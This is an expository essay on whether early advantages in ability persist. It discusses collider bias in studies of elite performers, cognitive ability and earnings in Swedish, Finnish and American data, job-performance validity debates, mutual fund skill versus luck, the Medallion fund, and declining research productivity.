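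Suppose 100 athletes each get a score from 1 to 3 for early performance and another for adult performance.

| | Adult score 1 | Adult score 2 | Adult score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Early score 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Early score 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Among all 100 people, those who performed better as adults had also performed better as children, on average. The mean early score was 1.67 for the weakest adults, 2.00 for the middle group and 2.33 for the best. Suppose a database of "elite athletes" lists only people whose two scores add up to at least 5, perhaps because it counts medals won at any age. Of the 35 people listed, the 25 with an adult score of 3 have a mean early score of 2.60, while the 10 with an adult score of 2 have a mean of 3.00. The best adults in the database seem to have performed worse as children than the middle group because anyone with an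 adult score of 2 needed an early score of 3 to be included.

Statisticians call this *collider bias* or Berkson's paradox. Michel Nivard used a simulation to argue that it explains the review's result. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the finding that early and adult performance were positively related in the simulated population but negatively related among the elite.

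The reversal depends on how people get into the sample. If the database instead listed everyone with an adult score of 2 or 3, regardless of early performance, the averages would stay at 2.00 and 2.33, with no reversal. Selecting people by adult performance alone doesn't change the average early performance at each adult level. For Nivard's explanation to work, early performance must affect who gets into the sample in some way other than through adult performance.

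That could easily happen in science. A Nobel nomination may reward brilliant early work by someone who did less later, and such people would make the nominees look like fast starters. It could also happen in sport, where early success brings coaching, funding and encouragement. A successful junior may therefore stay long enough to become a national-class adult, while a slow starter with the same adult potential may quit at 16. The slow starters who remain would then tend to be those good enough to become world-class. Selection doesn't explain the chess result as easily, because an adult top-ten ranking depends only on adult results, but that comparison covers only 24 players and may be due to chance.

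*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, tested the objection with simulations and with long-run data from chess and athletics. Both showed that looking only at successful people can weaken or reverse relationships and create trade-offs that don't exist in the wider population. The results depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the study defined "elite". This matters because, in the review's own summary of earlier research, early performance helps in the general population and among good but not outstanding adults, and the relationship turns negative only at the very top, where selection is most severe.

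### How much of the review survives

Güllich and colleagues anticipated two statistical objections, range restriction (people at the top differ little from one another) and *regression to the mean* (people with extreme scores tend to get less extreme ones when measured again). They argued that neither would explain why early and adult performance were negatively related among the elite, or why practice had opposite effects at junior and senior levels.

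The reply shows why those two objections don't explain the negative relationship. Range restriction by itself usually weakens a relationship without reversing it, and regression to the mean would pull fast starters back towards the others without putting them behind. But the reply doesn't rebut Nivard's objection, because collider bias produces the same reversal cited as evidence. Collider bias can also reverse the apparent effect of practice. If early specialisation improves junior results, and junior results help people get into the sample, specialisation can look harmful among the adults in it.

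Macnamara and Hambrick, who co-wrote the review, later explained the findings in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* but did not address this objection. Macnamara described the best adults as late bloomers, and Hambrick said he found the results hard to believe at first. Edson Filho, a sports psychologist who was not involved in the review, pointed out that it leaves out money and coaching. Either could affect both early progress and the chance to try several activities. For example, a family that can pay for three sports can probably also pay for good coaching later.

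The counts still show that most elite adults in these fields weren't elite children, so a programme that admits only the best children will miss most of the future elite. The negative relationship among the very best still describes the people studied, most securely in sport, where the samples are large. It isn't good evidence that early success holds anybody back or that a child who wants to be a world-class violinist should also take up the flute. To test that, researchers would need to follow everyone who starts, including those who quit, or assign some children to broader training.

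The review's data don't fully support its advice on choosing children for elite programmes. Güllich and colleagues say that top early performance is not a sensible criterion, and recommend looking for children who are above average but not at the top and who practise several disciplines. In the example of 10,000 athletes, a programme with 95 places that took all the elite juniors would get 17 future elite seniors. If it filled those places at random from everyone else, it would get fewer than one on average. The recommended criterion might do better than random choice, but nobody has shown that it would find more than 17. A programme can make up for missing some of the other 44 future elite seniors by letting people join later.

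## Cognitive ability and life outcomes in whole populations

Surveys that test thousands of ordinary teenagers and follow them for decades can show whether ability helps most people up to some level and then stops helping, as long as enough of the teenagers have high scores. Studies of gifted children and world champions cover too little of the population to show this.

### Whether the benefits level off

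Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, combined four such surveys, with 48,558 participants in the United States and Britain from 1957 onwards. For each education, work, health and social outcome, they compared a straight-line prediction from ability in youth with one that could curve. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variance, depending on the outcome. Allowing a curve raised the variance explained by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and the few larger curves did not recur in other surveys. They found no level at which higher scores stopped being beneficial, and no harm from very high scores.

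That 0.1 is weaker evidence against a threshold than it looks, because even a complete threshold would barely change the share of variance explained. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line up to IQ 120 and then stops rising. If a straight line explains 10 percent of the variance, adding a simple curve raises that to only about 10.16 percent, because just one person in eleven scores above 120. The better evidence is that Brown and colleagues looked for a threshold and didn't find one, in a sample that should include about 4,400 people with scores above 120.

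The four surveys include few people with very high scores. If the participants were typical of the population, about 480 scored above 135 and about 66 above 145. *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (Warne, 2025) reports that only one person in 31,500 reaches 160, so the surveys together would contain one or two. Warne, chief scientist at a testing company, concludes that the benefits of intelligence never plateau or diminish. The surveys are good evidence against a dramatic change in these benefits near 120. Above 135, the case for Warne's conclusion depends on the differences within the top 1 percent in the Johns Hopkins follow-up.

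The evidence on happiness and mental health is more mixed. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* found no sign that a curve fitted the link between intelligence and wellbeing better than a straight line. But Czerwiński, Atroszko and Konarski found that curves generally fitted the link between intelligence and mental health better. They suggest that very intelligent people may have problems specific to them, even if their mental health is as good as other people's or better. A curve can fit better without bending much, so this result doesn't support the claim that very high intelligence makes people miserable.

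### Ability among the best-paid men

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), a well-known Swedish study, seems to contradict these findings. It compared 59,000 men's scores on the army's ability test, taken at conscription, with their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Better-paid men had higher scores over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, or IQ 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent, according to Linköping University (2023). Ability also did not distinguish the most prestigious occupations, such as doctors, judges and members of parliament, from each other.

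The study shows how ability varies with income, whereas the threshold hypothesis is about how income varies with ability. Ability can level off at high incomes even if income keeps rising with ability, so the study doesn't show that intelligence stops raising income at the top, as many readers concluded. In the invented example below, abler people are more likely to get a well-paid job, and a tenth of the well-paid are then chosen at random to get a top salary.

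| Ability | People | Earn €35,000 | Earn €70,000 | Earn €200,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 800 | 760 | 36 | 4 | €37,400 |
| High | 160 | 120 | 36 | 4 | €47,000 |
| Very high | 40 | 20 | 18 | 2 | €59,000 |

People earning €70,000 and people earning €200,000 have the same mix of abilities, so ability plateaus among high earners. Yet average pay keeps rising with ability, by €9,600 at the first step up in ability and €12,000 at the second. The Swedish plateau is therefore compatible with the straight lines that Brown and colleagues found. It suggests that something other than test scores determines who among the well-paid becomes very well paid.

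Luck is one possible explanation for the plateau in cognitive ability among top earners. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that influenced the Swedish study. In the model, simulated people make repeated attempts at something, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled people are rare, and they succeed nearly every time anyway, so a lucky start adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people are common, and the lucky ones among them fill the very top, so average skill there can be lower than it is slightly further down.

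The model shows that luck could produce the Swedish pattern, but other causes could too. One of the Swedish researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is born into. Able men may also choose medicine or research over better-paid work. The study measured only cognitive ability, and only in men in Sweden, where very high salaries are less common than in the United States.

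### The same test in Finland

Finland also conscripted nearly all its young men and gave them similar tests. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis for Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, again using their earnings between ages 35 and 45. The results for the two countries are very similar for the bottom 90 percent of earners, but in Finland average ability rose faster near the top instead of reaching a plateau. Men at the 80th percentile for earnings had an average test score near the 60th percentile, those at the 90th were near the 68th, and the top 1 percent were at about the 80th.

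The share of men in the army's highest score band shows the same contrast, rising to 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners in Finland but falling steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings in Sweden.

Terviö also grouped the men by ability and compared their earnings, which bears on whether returns diminish. Earnings rose with ability at every level, and rose faster near the top. Some of this steepening occurs because a few very large salaries raise the average in euros, but a smaller steepening remained when he used the men's earnings ranks instead.

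He called the note a very preliminary first draft and could not explain why the countries differ. One possible reason is the division between salary and capital income, because business owners can often choose which to take. Another is that some of Sweden's future top earners made less effort on the test. The Swedish army tested men before service, including some who never served, whereas the Finnish army tested only those who reported for service. But more than 85 percent of Finland's top earners had served, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to hide a plateau. The coarse nine-point scale that both armies used doesn't explain the difference either, since finer scores gave the same result in Finland. Because the results differ between two such similar countries, the Swedish plateau can't be treated as a general fact about high earners.

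### Chief executives

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the Swedish army records to study CEOs, a highly paid group. Their data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. When the men were 18, the army measured their height and cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man and rated his persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Economists call the psychologist's rating non-cognitive ability.

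The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 8 percent for non-cognitive ability, the top 26 percent for height and the top 5 percent for the best-predicting combination of the three. His pay was in the top 0.1 percent. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still almost 10 times as much after adjustment for the three traits. The traits explain about a tenth of the pay premium by the usual calculation.

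For each chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. This suggests that an early lead in ability is not enough to reach the top.

Ability still mattered among the men who became chief executives. Those with better traits ran larger companies and earned more, and the relationship was nearly linear but weak. As with other superstar pay, we can't infer how talented these men were from the size of their pay premium. A test at 18 also doesn't measure what they learned over the next thirty years.

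Doctors, lawyers and engineers had slightly higher cognitive scores than the heads of large companies, while finance professionals were very well paid without especially high scores. This supports the idea that the plateau among top earners arises partly because some of the ablest men chose other careers.

### Earnings over a career

If slower learners caught up at work, the link between youth ability and pay should weaken as people get older. *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes* (Lin, Lutter and Ruhm, 2016) tested this with a survey of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. The participants took the US military's entrance test at ages 16 to 23, and many were still reporting their incomes around age 50. The table shows how much more people earned at each age for each additional standard deviation of ability (15 IQ points), as a percentage of the average income at that age. The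 figures adjust for family background, some personality traits and other characteristics.

| Age | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 17% | 10% | 29% |
| 38 | 24% | 19% | 28% |
| 48 | 26% | 22% | 29% |

In 2014 dollars, the advantage grew from about $5,400 a year at 28 to about $13,300 at 48. As a percentage, it grew quickly for people in their twenties and slowly after that, with no sign of reversing before 50.

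Nearly all the growth in percentage terms came from men. Women's advantage was already 29 percent at age 28 and did not change after that. Lin and colleagues traced much of the early difference between the sexes to working hours, since women with higher scores tended to have children later and so worked more in their twenties.

Part of men's early growth is also less impressive than it looks. Stewart-Williams describes a study by Tobias Edwards and Colin DeYoung of nearly 19,000 Americans from two generations in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*. Intelligence barely predicted earnings around age 20, presumably because many able people were still studying. Technical ability brought higher pay early on and slightly lower pay later. A future engineer starts out earning less than a mechanic of the same age, so their pay would diverge even if neither got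 better at the job.

Jeffrey Zax and Daniel Rees found in 2002 that the effect of IQ at 17 on earnings was almost twice as large at 53 as at 35. Their sample was about 3,000 men who had been in their last year at Wisconsin high schools in 1957, so the result is weak evidence about women or other generations. In a German study of 4,387 people, *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, Deutschmann, Becker and Wu (2025) found that the link between ability and pay was stable from the first job to about the age of 40.

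Changes in the economy could be mistaken for an effect of age. Computers may have raised the pay of able people in the 1990s, just as Lin and colleagues' participants reached their thirties. But able Americans born about 20 years later had a similar advantage at the same ages, at least up to 29. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* found that ability had about the same effect on the education and occupations of Americans who were at high school in 1960 as on those of the later group. Many of the 1960 students had dropped out of the study, which makes the comparison less certain.

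Pay can keep diverging between people with higher and lower scores for several reasons. Employers don't know how good a new worker is, so they rely on certificates at first and adjust pay as they find out. Skills may also make it easier to acquire further skills, as in the models where gains compound. And people with higher scores work more hours, so they build up more experience. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of their income advantage came from higher hourly wages, and the rest came from longer hours.

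Promotion can reconcile these findings with the evidence that ability predicts performance ratings slightly less well among experienced workers. Studies of a single job compare only the people still in it. If the most able clerks become managers, the remaining clerks may differ little in performance, while pay gaps among the original recruits keep growing.

A lasting pay gap doesn't prove a lasting lead in skill. Someone who gets a good first job because they learn quickly may keep the higher salary long after colleagues have learned to do the work just as well.

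### How much runs through schooling

That possibility becomes more serious if ability works mainly by getting people better qualifications. In *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, Hauser (2010) argued that schooling accounts for almost all of the effect of IQ on economic success. He found that IQ made little difference among people with equal schooling. Deutschmann and colleagues found the same in Germany, where employers rely heavily on specific qualifications.

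Researchers usually split the effect like this:

total effect of ability = direct effect + effect through schooling

Suppose 15 extra IQ points lead to 1.5 more years of school, and each year raises pay by 8 percent. The extra schooling then raises pay by about 12 percent. If the total effect of the 15 points on pay is 15 percent, the direct effect of ability is only about 3 percent.

Of the population evidence, this fits the 2012 argument best. Perhaps quick learners get into better courses but then do no better than others with the same training. The pay gap would then persist because employers keep rewarding the degree, or because graduates learned useful things that people without the degree never had the chance to learn.

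Comparing people with equal schooling tends to hide the effect of ability. Two people who both finished a law degree, one with an IQ of 105 and the other with 130, probably differ in more than IQ. The one with the lower IQ may have needed more persistence or richer parents to get through, and both also help a career. The same problem arises at a college that admits students for either test scores or portfolios, where admitted students with lower scores tend to have better portfolios.

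Researchers can also make the opposite error and attribute the effects of ability to schooling, because abler people tend to stay in school longer. When Adams and colleagues added the army's measures to their equations for chief executives' pay, the apparent effect of education fell by about a third. Schooling also does not explain all the differences in achievement among very able people. In the Johns Hopkins study, participants with higher scores at 13 obtained more patents than others with the same level of degree.

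### Wealth

There is only weak evidence that a lead in wealth lasts even longer than a lead in pay, though someone who earns more each year could save more and end up much richer. In 2007 Jay Zagorsky used the same survey as Lin and colleagues and found that Americans with higher IQs earned more but were no wealthier once he adjusted for income and other factors.

*Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability and adult financial well-being* found that savings rose with childhood ability, and more steeply at higher levels of ability. This link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for income, so more able people seem to have saved more because they earned more. People of average ability had the most debt, and those at both extremes had the least. Stress about money fell linearly as ability rose. Most of the curvature in the wealth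 results came from the extremes of ability, where there are the fewest people.

Adjusting for income tests only whether able people build more wealth from the same income. They may not, but they can still end up richer through higher pay, and a study that compares only people with the same income leaves out that advantage.

### Family background, personality and luck

All these studies measured ability before the outcome, so a high salary can't have raised the test score. Something else could still have caused both the score and the salary. Children of educated parents get more practice at the kind of problem the tests contain, and they get introductions, money and advice. In Lin and colleagues' data, adjusting for family background and other personal characteristics reduced the apparent effect of ability on income by 25 to 30 percent. Adding self-esteem, sociability and a sense of control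 over one's life reduced it by a further 5 to 10 percent. Better measures of personality might reduce it more.

But researchers can also adjust for too much. Marriage and place of residence may depend partly on ability, so adjusting for them can remove some of ability's effect. Adjusting for family background raises a similar problem, since parents pass on genes as well as advantages.

Comparing siblings removes much of the effect of family background, because they grew up in the same home. But siblings tend to have similar scores, so luck on the day of the test makes up more of the difference between them than between unrelated people, which makes ability look less important than it is.

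Ability explains at most about a quarter of the variance in any of the outcomes Brown and colleagues studied, and usually much less. Lin and colleagues likewise concluded that it isn't the main source of inequality in earnings. Part of the unexplained variance is luck, which remains even when researchers allow for everything they can measure, but part comes from motivation, health, career preferences and errors in the data.

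### How well tests predict job performance

In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues cut Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of the correlation between ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. They disputed the correction for range restriction and did not collect new data on workers.

Researchers can test applicants and compare the scores of those hired with their later performance, or they can test existing employees, which is quicker and much more common. The correction to the correlation between scores and performance depends on how much hiring has narrowed the range of scores. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had estimated this narrowing from studies of applicants, where it can be severe, and then applied those estimates to studies of existing employees, where it is usually slight.

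For example, suppose a company hires the half of its applicants with the highest test scores. Scores among staff then vary only 60 percent as much as among all applicants, and a correlation of 0.31 among staff implies about 0.48 among applicants. If the company instead hires the half who interview best, and interview ratings correlate only 0.3 with test scores, scores among staff vary 97 percent as much as among applicants, and the correction raises 0.31 only to about 0.32.

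In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected in 2023 that the range of ability among existing staff can be much narrower than Sackett and colleagues assumed, so omitting the correction makes the estimate too low. Staff have usually passed several hurdles, and some who struggled have left. Sackett and colleagues replied that researchers can't tell how large the correction should be without knowing how a company chose its staff, and that making no correction is safer than guessing at a large one. Nobody recorded the necessary details for most of the old studies, so the dispute over those data may never be settled.

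The estimate from this century's studies is lower still, at 0.22. Sackett and colleagues suggested that this is because work has changed, with fewer factory jobs in the data and more emphasis on teamwork, which reasoning tests predict less well. The table shows what each figure would mean for two workers in the same job whose IQs are 15 points apart, if ability and performance follow bell curves.

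| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Chance that the worker with the higher IQ performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Sackett and colleagues, older studies | 0.31 | 59% |
| Sackett and colleagues, studies from this century | 0.22 | 56% |

Even on the highest estimate, of two workers, the one with the lower IQ does better about a third of the time. Most of these studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and the corrected figures already allow for supervisors often disagreeing about the same person.

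## Long-run records of markets and research fields

Investment funds have records covering decades, while a supervisor's rating covers a year or two of one person's work. Rival funds have a strong incentive to copy whatever works, so a lead in finance should be hard to keep.

### How closing funds makes luck look like skill

The 2012 commenter compared people who seem brilliant with fund managers who seem skilled. If a company launches 16 funds whose managers have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, then on average one fund will beat it in each of the first four years. Likewise, an average of one in sixteen equally competent generals will win four even battles in a row.

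If the company then closes every fund that won once or never, five funds typically disappear. The other eleven have beaten the market in 64 percent of their years, and an investor who sees only those eleven will think the company is good at picking shares. The fund with the perfect record still has an even chance of winning next year. A fair test has to include the closed funds and check whether past winners keep winning.

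### Whether winning funds keep winning

In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart studied 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, about a third of which had closed by the end of that period. Each January, he sorted the funds into tenths by their return in the previous year. Over the following year, the top tenth earned about 8 percentage points more than the bottom tenth.

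Of that 8-point lead, 4.6 points came from the types of share the funds held. The most important type was shares that had risen over the past year, which tend to keep rising for a while. Most of the funds that held many of these shares seem to have done so by accident. Fees and trading costs explained another 1.7 points, and nearly all the rest came from unusually bad results among the worst funds. More than 80 percent of the funds in the top tenth had dropped out of it a year later. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, found that even the one-year pattern disappeared in data from outside Carhart's period.

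Newer figures come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which has an interest in the result because it earns money from index funds. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their group in 2021. Fifteen stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. Chance alone would leave one in sixteen, or about 21, and the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance too.

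Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49 percent stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Carhart's results are a reason for caution, because funds that hold the same type of share tend to rank highly together while that type does well.

One of the scorecard's comparisons understates how often successful funds repeated their success. Only 30 percent of the funds in the top half from 2016 to 2020 were also in the top half from 2021 to 2025, and Ganti and colleagues compare this with the 50 percent expected from chance. But 36 percent of these funds had closed, merged or changed style in the meantime. Among the rest, 47 percent stayed in the top half, which is close to the rate expected from chance.

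### Skill that a yearly ranking misses

Managers can differ in skill even if last year's winners rarely repeat. As Cochrane explains in notes on fund performance, the spread in funds' average returns due to luck shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of years. If luck moves a fund's yearly return by about 5 percentage points, it moves a sixteen-year average by only about 1.25 points, so differences in skill are much easier to see in long records.

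*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) used each fund's whole history between 1984 and 2006 to compare the actual spread of results with 10,000 simulations in which no manager had any skill. Few funds seemed skilled enough to cover their costs. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* adds that Fama and French expect cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3 percent of active ones.

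Before fees, however, the gap between the best and worst funds was wider than luck alone could explain. The results were consistent with a standard deviation in true skill of about 1.25 percentage points a year. If luck has a standard deviation of 5 points a year, skill would explain half of the variance in sixteen-year records but only 6 percent in single-year results. If one year's winners don't repeat, that is therefore only weak evidence that all managers are equally good.

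Researchers still disagree about how much skill mutual fund managers have. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) used simulated data to show that Fama and French's test tends to miss skilled funds, while a rival test from 2006 finds skilled funds even when there are none. Harvey and Liu's corrected tests gave an answer between the two.

Fama and French also point out that, before costs, one active investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. If every manager learned twice as much, the average manager would still not beat the market. Managers' returns could therefore differ only slightly even if all of them had learned far more than the core.

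A fund's percentage lead over its benchmark can also shrink because the fund has grown, even as that lead earns more money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, give the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he beat his benchmark by 2 percent a month on about $40 million, or $0.8 million a month. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2 percent a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion, or over $20 million a month.

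Differences in performance between funds lasted up to ten years when measured in dollars. This is probably the best evidence for durable skill among ordinary funds, although a fund's size also depends on marketing, and a small edge earns a large sum in a large fund. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that marketing can't extract money from the market if the manager has no skill.

### When rivals can read the method

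Once an academic journal publishes a trading strategy, anyone can copy it, so comparing returns before and after publication provides a test of what copying does. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 variables that researchers had used to predict which shares would do well. Returns were 26 percent lower outside the period the original researchers had studied, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 percent a year in the original data would earn 7.4 percent in new data and 4.2 percent after publication.

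Researchers who try many patterns tend to publish the ones that happened to work, and this luck explains at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the second drop to investors who read the research. McLean told Fortune (2012) that their trading moves prices closer to what the shares are worth, which leaves less profit for the next person.

Copying didn't remove the whole advantage. Returns stayed higher for strategies that relied on risky or hard-to-trade shares, where imitation costs more. In 2020, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found that, of 39 countries, only the United States had a reliable fall in returns after publication. Publishing a method therefore lets rivals catch up only if they can also use it cheaply.

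### Test scores and trading in Finland

None of these studies measured the managers' cognitive ability. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2012), in *IQ, trading behavior, and performance*, measured it for private investors by linking the Finnish army's test scores to records of individual share trades. Men with higher scores were better at picking shares and at timing their purchases and sales. They were also less prone to the common and expensive habit of selling winning shares while holding on to losers.

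Anybody can learn to avoid that habit from a short book, so this part of the lead could fade as other investors do so. Picking shares is different because it depends on knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect. The study controlled for wealth, age and trading frequency, but more able men may also have had better-informed friends and colleagues. It also compared investors with each other and didn't test whether the gap narrowed as they gained experience.

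### Medallion

Medallion, a fund run by mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, is the leading case of a lasting edge in finance. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports finance professor Bradford Cornell's analysis that the fund earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. With gains reinvested, $100 would have grown to about $400 million, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market. Fortune (2024) puts the average at almost 40 percent a year after fees through 2023.

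Luck is not a serious explanation for Medallion's 31 winning years in a row, even allowing for the selection bias in Cornell's choosing the fund because of its record. If each year were a coin toss, the chance of a given fund having such a run would be about one in two billion, so finding one would be very unlikely even among tens of thousands of funds.

The edge on each trade may be tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right 50.75 percent of the time. If its trades were independent bets of equal size, it would have roughly an even chance of winning more than it lost over 100 trades, and a 93 percent chance over 10,000. Medallion made millions of trades, often with borrowed money. An improvement in judgement too small to notice in an ordinary career can therefore be worth billions to someone who can use it often enough.

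In more than thirty years, rivals have not been able to learn what Medallion's staff know. Few people leave, partly because the work pays so well, and the firm has gone to court to protect its methods. Campbell Harvey, who also co-wrote the reassessment of fund skill, thinks other firms will work out the algorithms eventually. So far, secrecy has helped Medallion keep its lead for longer than the published strategies kept theirs.

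The fund has also stayed small, at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, because it has taken no outside money since 1993 and pays out its profits. Larger trades would move prices against it and use up the opportunities. To keep the rate of return high, Medallion's partners therefore gave up, at least inside the fund, most of the compounding that Kelly's gambler gets.

Renaissance's two funds for outside investors don't use Medallion's strategy, and their results have been ordinary. They gained 8.5 and 3.2 percent in 2018, when Medallion gained 76 percent. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports gains of 4.5 and 14 percent for the first seven months of 2026. If Medallion's success came just from employing unusually intelligent people, its sister funds should have done better. The advantage seems to come from particular methods, data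 and computer systems that a team has built up over decades, so it is weak evidence about whether one quick learner would stay ahead of another.

### Learning known facts and finding new ones

Scientists publish most of what they find, so a lead in research can't depend on secrecy for long. Researchers stay ahead by making new discoveries, which many people suspect is becoming harder.

That suspicion concerns how much a field gains from discovering new facts, while the 2012 argument concerns how much one person gains from learning facts that somebody already knows. These returns can move in opposite directions. Some of the ablest people of the seventeenth century were needed to discover calculus, but a schoolchild can now learn its basics in a year. New discoveries could require ten times the resources while existing knowledge stayed just as useful to a student.

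The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law for the growth of a field's knowledge in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and developed it in later books:

knowledge = c × log(information)

In this formula, knowledge equals a constant, c, times the logarithm of information. Information is everything researchers have recorded, and knowledge is the much smaller part that gives real insight. With logarithms to base 10, a field with a million recorded items has 6c units of knowledge. It needs ten million items to reach 7c and a hundred million to reach 8c. If the literature grows by a constant percentage each year, knowledge grows by only a constant amount each year.

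Rescher reasoned that a new item matters in proportion to the fraction it adds to the existing stock, so the thousandth item adds 1,000 times as much as the millionth. Mammen found the same 1/n rate of decline for ever finer statistical questions. But Rescher's rule is an assumption about how to count insight, and nobody has an independent measure to test it against. It also can't account for a late discovery, such as the structure of DNA, that makes thousands of older facts more useful.

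### Chips and the cost of progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used measurable outputs instead in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity through this equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35 percent a year. By 2014, maintaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. The last row of the table measures the same progress in transistors instead of percentages.

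| Computer chips | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort | 35 points | 1.9 points |
| Transistors added to each chip per unit of effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | over 150,000 |

Research productivity in chips therefore fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found that it also fell in research on crop yields and medicine, and estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years.

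The last row illustrates the main objection. A unit of research added vastly more transistors in 2014 than in 1971, so returns diminish when measured as percentage growth but rise steeply when measured in transistors. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because living standards have historically grown by a fairly steady percentage. That is a sensible choice for explaining economic growth, but it doesn't show that the typical researcher now discovers less.

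Other critics doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it, which lowers average output per researcher even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed patenting by American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable, so they concluded that something else was slowing growth. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms also file them to block competitors.

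A third measure, disruptiveness, is based on citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Average disruptiveness fell steeply over several decades. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the fall came from old papers whose reference lists were missing from the database, since a paper with no recorded references counts as fully disruptive. Park and his co-authors say the decline survives a correction for this, but the dispute is unresolved.

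Research productivity may have fallen as much as Bloom and colleagues estimate without researchers' output becoming more equal. If each discovery takes everyone 18 times as much effort, a researcher who used to make twice as many discoveries as a colleague can still make twice as many. International Mathematical Olympiad scores at about age 18 predicted later publications, which suggests that such differences persist.

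### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones studied how the growth of knowledge affects the people who must learn it. Newcomers have to reach the frontier of a field before they can extend it. If the frontier moves further away, they can study for longer, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams.

American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century fitted all three. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields, and the average team grew by about 17 percent per decade. In a separate study, Jones estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began active research at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

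These trends have other possible causes. Universities may demand more qualifications than the work requires, young scientists may wait longer for jobs and grants, and cheap communication makes teams easier to run. The end of the Soviet Union provided a better test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of work that few of them had seen. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found in 2016 that, after the Soviet collapse, teams grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest. Jones's explanation predicts this, and cheaper communication would not obviously have had a larger effect in those branches.

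A heavier burden can make quick learning more valuable even if everyone reaches the frontier in the end. Suppose two people start studying at 18 and retire at 65. One needs 10 years to reach the frontier and the other needs 15. They have 37 and 32 years left for research, so the fast learner has 16 percent more. If the frontier moves twice as far away, they need 20 and 30 years. The fast learner then has 27 years left for research and the slow one has 17, a difference of 59 percent.

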